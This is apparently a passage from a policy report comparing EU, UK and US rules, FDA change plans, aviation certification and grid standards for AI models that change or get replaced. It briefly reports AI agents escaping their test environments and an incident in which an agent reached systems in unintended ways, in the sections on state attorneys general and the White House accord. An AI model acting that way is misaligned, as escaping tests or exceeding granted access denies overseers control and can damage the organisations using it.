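The oversight duty has a different weakness, because busy clerks may still miss many mistakes when a provider supplies a stop button and a clear display, and the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many they catch.

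#### When the model changes

Under the Act, a provider must reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification, which is broadly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them in its first assessment.

This could work well for a company that retrains its own pressure-monitoring model each winter. A company that rents a language model would find it harder, because it can't describe a replacement that its supplier hasn't built yet. But the Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs. A provider could use that agreement to insist on a fixed version and notice before the supplier retires it.

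### When the EU's rules apply

Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up enforcement authorities. The dates below come from the amended Act, and the first four also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
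|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

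Older systems that aren't meant for public authorities stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of system, so a company that sells one unit of a stand-alone system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

This gives companies a reason to release systems early and leave them unchanged. The exemption could last decades for a simple pressure sensor but may be brief for an AI agent, because replacing the agent's language model looks like a significant change of design. But the regulation doesn't define the term, so a company could argue that its design is the surrounding software and that the model is a replaceable part.

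Some industries are covered by their own laws rather than the Act's main high-risk regime. The amendment moved machinery out of that regime, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Act already left aircraft to aviation law in much the same way.

### European rules for banks and their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers a bank's technology whether or not it contains AI. A bank must test the systems behind its critical functions at least once a year. It must also record, test and approve changes to its systems, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. Its contract with each of these suppliers must include precise performance targets and a right to inspect.

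These rules suit a variable component fairly well because they concern how the bank manages the component, not how it works inside. They are harder to reconcile with what AI suppliers offer. If the refund desk counted as a critical function, a contract promising only "best-effort availability" would lack a precise target. A bank also can't test and approve a change it hasn't heard about. A fixed model version solves only part of this problem, because the supplier can still change its servers.

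#### Supervising the suppliers directly

A bank has little power to inspect a company that serves half the banking industry, so regulators now supervise some suppliers themselves. In the UK, the Treasury designates companies as critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four: the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on 13 July 2026.

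The EU's financial authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. Its 19 companies include the same four groups, as well as data centre operators and consultancies. Neither list included OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that mainly develops AI models.

Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) explains that the UK's resilience rules apply to the systemic services that a designated company provides to the financial sector. Regulators therefore don't necessarily oversee the AI models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to through their clouds. For example, the rules might cover an Amazon service that a bank's payment records depend on, but not the Claude model that the bank rents through Amazon.

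A parliamentary committee welcomed the designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The argument for adding them is the risk of common-cause failure. If 20 banks each rent an AI agent from a different software company to handle refunds, and 12 of those agents run on the same model, a fault in that model could stop refunds at 12 banks at once. A regulator with records from all 20 banks could see this shared dependence, which no bank could see from its own contracts alone.

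### The US banking guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for predicting how likely a borrower is to default. The guidance covers how a bank tests a model before use, compares its estimates with actual outcomes, and checks models bought from suppliers.

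The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving", and simple rule-based programs. At the refund desk, it would therefore cover a statistical score that estimates the chance of fraud, but not the agent that reads the score and pays the money or the short program that blocks payments above $1,000. The rule-based program is easy to test, but the agent is the hardest of the three to check.

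Leaving agents out of the guidance has a limited practical effect. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still cover the excluded tools. Supervisors can criticise poor risk management when it leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. A bank whose agent paid thousands of false claims couldn't defend itself by saying that the guidance excludes agents.

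Banks lack a shared description of good practice. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that bankers must work out many of the problems with AI agents themselves. One bank might check 100 decisions a day while another checks none, and neither would know what its examiner expected. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask the industry about its use of AI, including agents.

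#### Pressure for stricter rules

On 24 September, the attorneys general of more than 20 states asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026). They warned that AI could soon threaten the financial system and critical infrastructure, and wanted federal oversight of how companies test their models. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) presents their request as the opposite of what the banking regulators did.

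The two sides are partly discussing different things. The attorneys general were responding to reports of AI agents escaping their test environments, and they mainly want rules for the companies that build advanced models. Congress could do everything the letter asks without giving banks advice on how many refund decisions to check.

The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee cited the growing risks from AI in asking regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Six unnamed people told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) that by October banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain those risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Regulators can scrutinise banks informally faster than they can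 issue new guidance, but other banks learn little from informal scrutiny.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest method for handling software that changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application instead. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application.

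The FDA's guidance asks manufacturers to describe in the plan each change they intend to make. The plan should also explain how they will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and state the standard that a new version must meet. Finally, it should assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. The device must keep its original purpose.

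Suppose a company that sells software for marking possible cancers on mammograms wants to retrain its model as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan might require the company to test each new version on 400 images of cancers not used in training, and to release that version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is above 85%.

If a new version finds 352 of the 400, its measured rate is 88%, with a margin of

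$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{400}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The range runs from 84.8% to 91.2%, so the version narrowly fails. The manufacturer must keep the old version, improve the new one or ask the FDA for a separate review. With 1,600 images, the margin would be 1.6 points and the same 88% would pass. The plan therefore has to set both the test size and the pass mark, and the manufacturer can't lower either after seeing the results.

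This approach works well for replacing a model, provided that the manufacturer controls it. It works less well for a device built on an outside supplier's language model, because the FDA expects specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and a plan to adopt whatever the supplier releases next isn't specific enough. A plan also doesn't remove variation from run to run, so the manufacturer would have to repeat each test case several times and include consistency in the pass criteria.

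### Aviation: why certification expects predictable software

Aircraft makers usually show that their software is safe by following DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. The standard has five levels, based on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace the code to those requirements and test it against them. At the strictest level, they also show that every condition in each decision in the code can change the outcome by itself.

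A conventional program might lower the landing gear if the aircraft is below a certain height and speed. An inspector can find the two conditions in the code, see which requirement they satisfy and check the test for each. If every part of the code serves a requirement, the software is unlikely to do anything unintended.

This method doesn't work for a neural network that recognises runways, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples, and no engineer can trace one of those numbers to a requirement. Testing every line of code doesn't help much either, because the network runs essentially the same multiplications for every picture. Testing one image can therefore run nearly all of the code without showing how the network will handle the next image.

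In an aircraft, predicting how a neural network will respond to an input that nobody tested, such as a wet runway at sunset, is harder than keeping its output consistent from run to run. A network that stays fixed after training and runs on its own computer in the aircraft can give the same output for the same input every time, because no other customers' requests change the order of its arithmetic.

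#### What the FAA and EASA propose

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The agency wants to start with lower-risk uses and apply that experience to more demanding ones. A manufacturer can test a particular version of a learned system and then treat any update as a design change. If a system kept learning in flight, two identical aircraft could behave differently a month after leaving the factory, and neither would match the version the manufacturer had tested.

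The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into systems that assist a person, systems that work in a team with a person, and advanced automation. Its guidance so far concentrates on the first two levels. A developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, light and runway type. It then has to show that its data cover those conditions, that the trained model works on examples it hasn't seen, and that the version installed in the aircraft still behaves like the one developed in the laboratory. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal to turn this work into rules.

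This approach links data to operating conditions instead of linking code to requirements. It is a sensible substitute, but the evidence is weaker because nobody can list every condition missing from a set of photographs, whereas an inspector can see that a line of code has no requirement. For the most severe failures, there would still be no feasible test to show that they happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Developers could keep the network's job small and use conventional software to limit what it can do.

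The certification rules for aircraft don't cover SMART, the FAA's tool for traffic managers, because it runs on the ground.

### Industrial control and power

Most of the rules written specifically for AI in factories and power stations are voluntary. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Australia's cybersecurity centre, joined by agencies from several other countries, published principles for using AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI fails, check that each use justifies the risk, make someone responsible for it, and keep human oversight and fail-safes.

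Under the principles, language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these environments. An AI tool could still warn an engineer that a pump sounds unusual, while a conventional system shuts the pump down if the pressure passes a fixed limit. The principles also favour sending data from the control system to the AI over giving the AI permanent access to it. A faulty or hijacked model then has no direct route to the equipment.

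The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards, offers a general framework for managing AI risk. Its four parts cover assigning responsibility, understanding the setting, measuring the risks and acting on them. NIST is also developing a version for critical infrastructure. The framework can help a utility decide what to test, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

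North America's power grid has compulsory security standards that can apply to AI, though they weren't written for it. They cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. This would include an agent that opens and closes circuit breakers, but normally not a tool that forecasts tomorrow's demand. For the most important control systems, a utility has to keep a record of the installed software, test changes before making them, and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

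A utility could meet these requirements with a fixed model on its own computers, even if it replaced the model several times a year. They are harder to meet with a rented model, because the supplier can change the servers without telling the utility, which then cannot record or test the change.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its most advanced models during training and use, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them independently, and a committee of independent directors oversees the other three layers.

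The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones the companies have since accepted:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the technical controls |
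| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the committee of independent directors, which will check compliance |

These commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows that Congress might one day make its measures law. The deadlines are only for starting work. Stan notes that the accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for a year and still have met every deadline.

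The accord may still help organisations that rent these models. One of its aims is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways, which is a more serious version of what happened at PocketOS. But it covers the companies that build and run advanced models, not the banks and utilities that connect them to payment systems or pumps. An auditor could rate Anthropic's controls as excellent without learning that a customer had given its agent a credential that could delete everything.

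### Strict rules and exemptions

One side of the main dispute argues that rules written for fixed software keep useful tools out of use. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues more narrowly that AI changes too quickly for any fixed framework, and that the new banking guidance accounts for the risk of not using a good model, which the old guidance did not.

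Delaying an update for review can cause more mistakes than the review prevents. Suppose a new version of the refund agent's model would cut its error rate from 2% to 1%, but a review delays it by 90 days. If the delay causes 100 avoidable mistakes a day, it causes 9,000 in total. Suppose also that one new version in 20 has a hidden fault, which would add 1,000 wrong decisions a day for 12 days before anyone noticed. A perfect review would prevent $12{,}000 / 20 = 600$ mistakes on average, so the review would cause 15 times as many mistakes as it prevented.

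Opponents say exemptions leave the riskiest uses unexamined. The refund calculation works only because the bank can correct a wrong refund. If the same faulty version controlled a chemical plant's shutdown system, one mistake could kill people, and a 90-day delay would be worth accepting to catch the fault. The calculation also depends on knowing how often new versions are faulty, and exemptions give companies less reason to collect that evidence.

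Both sides have good objections to some of the current rules. Critics of exemptions are right that the US banking guidance is odd to exclude AI agents because of the technology they use, regardless of how much money they control. As a result, a bank gets less advice about a tool that takes actions than about one that produces a score for it to read. The EU's approach, based on what a failure could do, is better in principle, though the draft guidelines may still overlook advisory tools that operators have come to depend on.

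Fully reviewing every new version would leave organisations using outdated models or tempt them not to report changes, as critics of strict rules argue. The FDA's plans avoid much of this problem because the regulator examines the test once and the manufacturer applies it to each version. Banks and utilities could do the same without waiting for a new law, by writing down which changes they will accept and what a new version must achieve before they use it.

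An organisation can retest each new version of a model for a job that tolerates one failure in 1,000, but if the job tolerates only one in a billion, no test will finish before the next version arrives. In the second case, a regulator has good reason to keep the model out of the safety function, as CISA and its partners advise for language models.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What someone must show before use | What they must keep up | Whether it can handle a variable, frequently replaced model | Force in December 2026 |
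|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suitable accuracy, robustness, logging and oversight, usually by self-assessment for infrastructure | Monitoring, and logs for at least six months | Partly: a provider can plan some changes in advance, but a supplier's unplanned replacement may need a new assessment | Binding, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Tested systems, suitable contracts and an exit plan | Yearly tests of critical systems and control of changes | Yes, if the supplier announces its changes | Binding |
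| UK critical third parties | No approval of individual AI tools | Resilience of the supplier's systemic services | Not designed to judge a model's answers | Binding on the four companies designated in July |
| US banking guidance on models | Sound design and testing of statistical models | Validation and monitoring | No: it leaves out generative and agentic AI | Not enforceable |
| FDA change plans | A safe and effective device, and a test for future versions | The agreed test for every planned change | Yes for planned retraining, less so for a rented model | Binding on manufacturers that use a plan |
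| Aircraft certification | Code that engineers can trace to requirements and test | Approval of design changes | Not yet: the FAA and EASA are working on methods for models that stay fixed after training | Binding; the methods for AI are still developing |
| CISA and NIST guidance | An understanding of the risks and a good reason to use AI | Oversight, fail-safes and regular checks | Yes, mainly by keeping language models away from safety decisions | Voluntary |
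| North American grid security standards | Tests of changes to the most important control systems | Software records, and checks for unauthorised changes every 35 days | Yes for a fixed model on the utility's own computers | Binding |
| White House accord | No approval before release | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight | Yes, but it doesn't cover how customers use the models | Voluntary |
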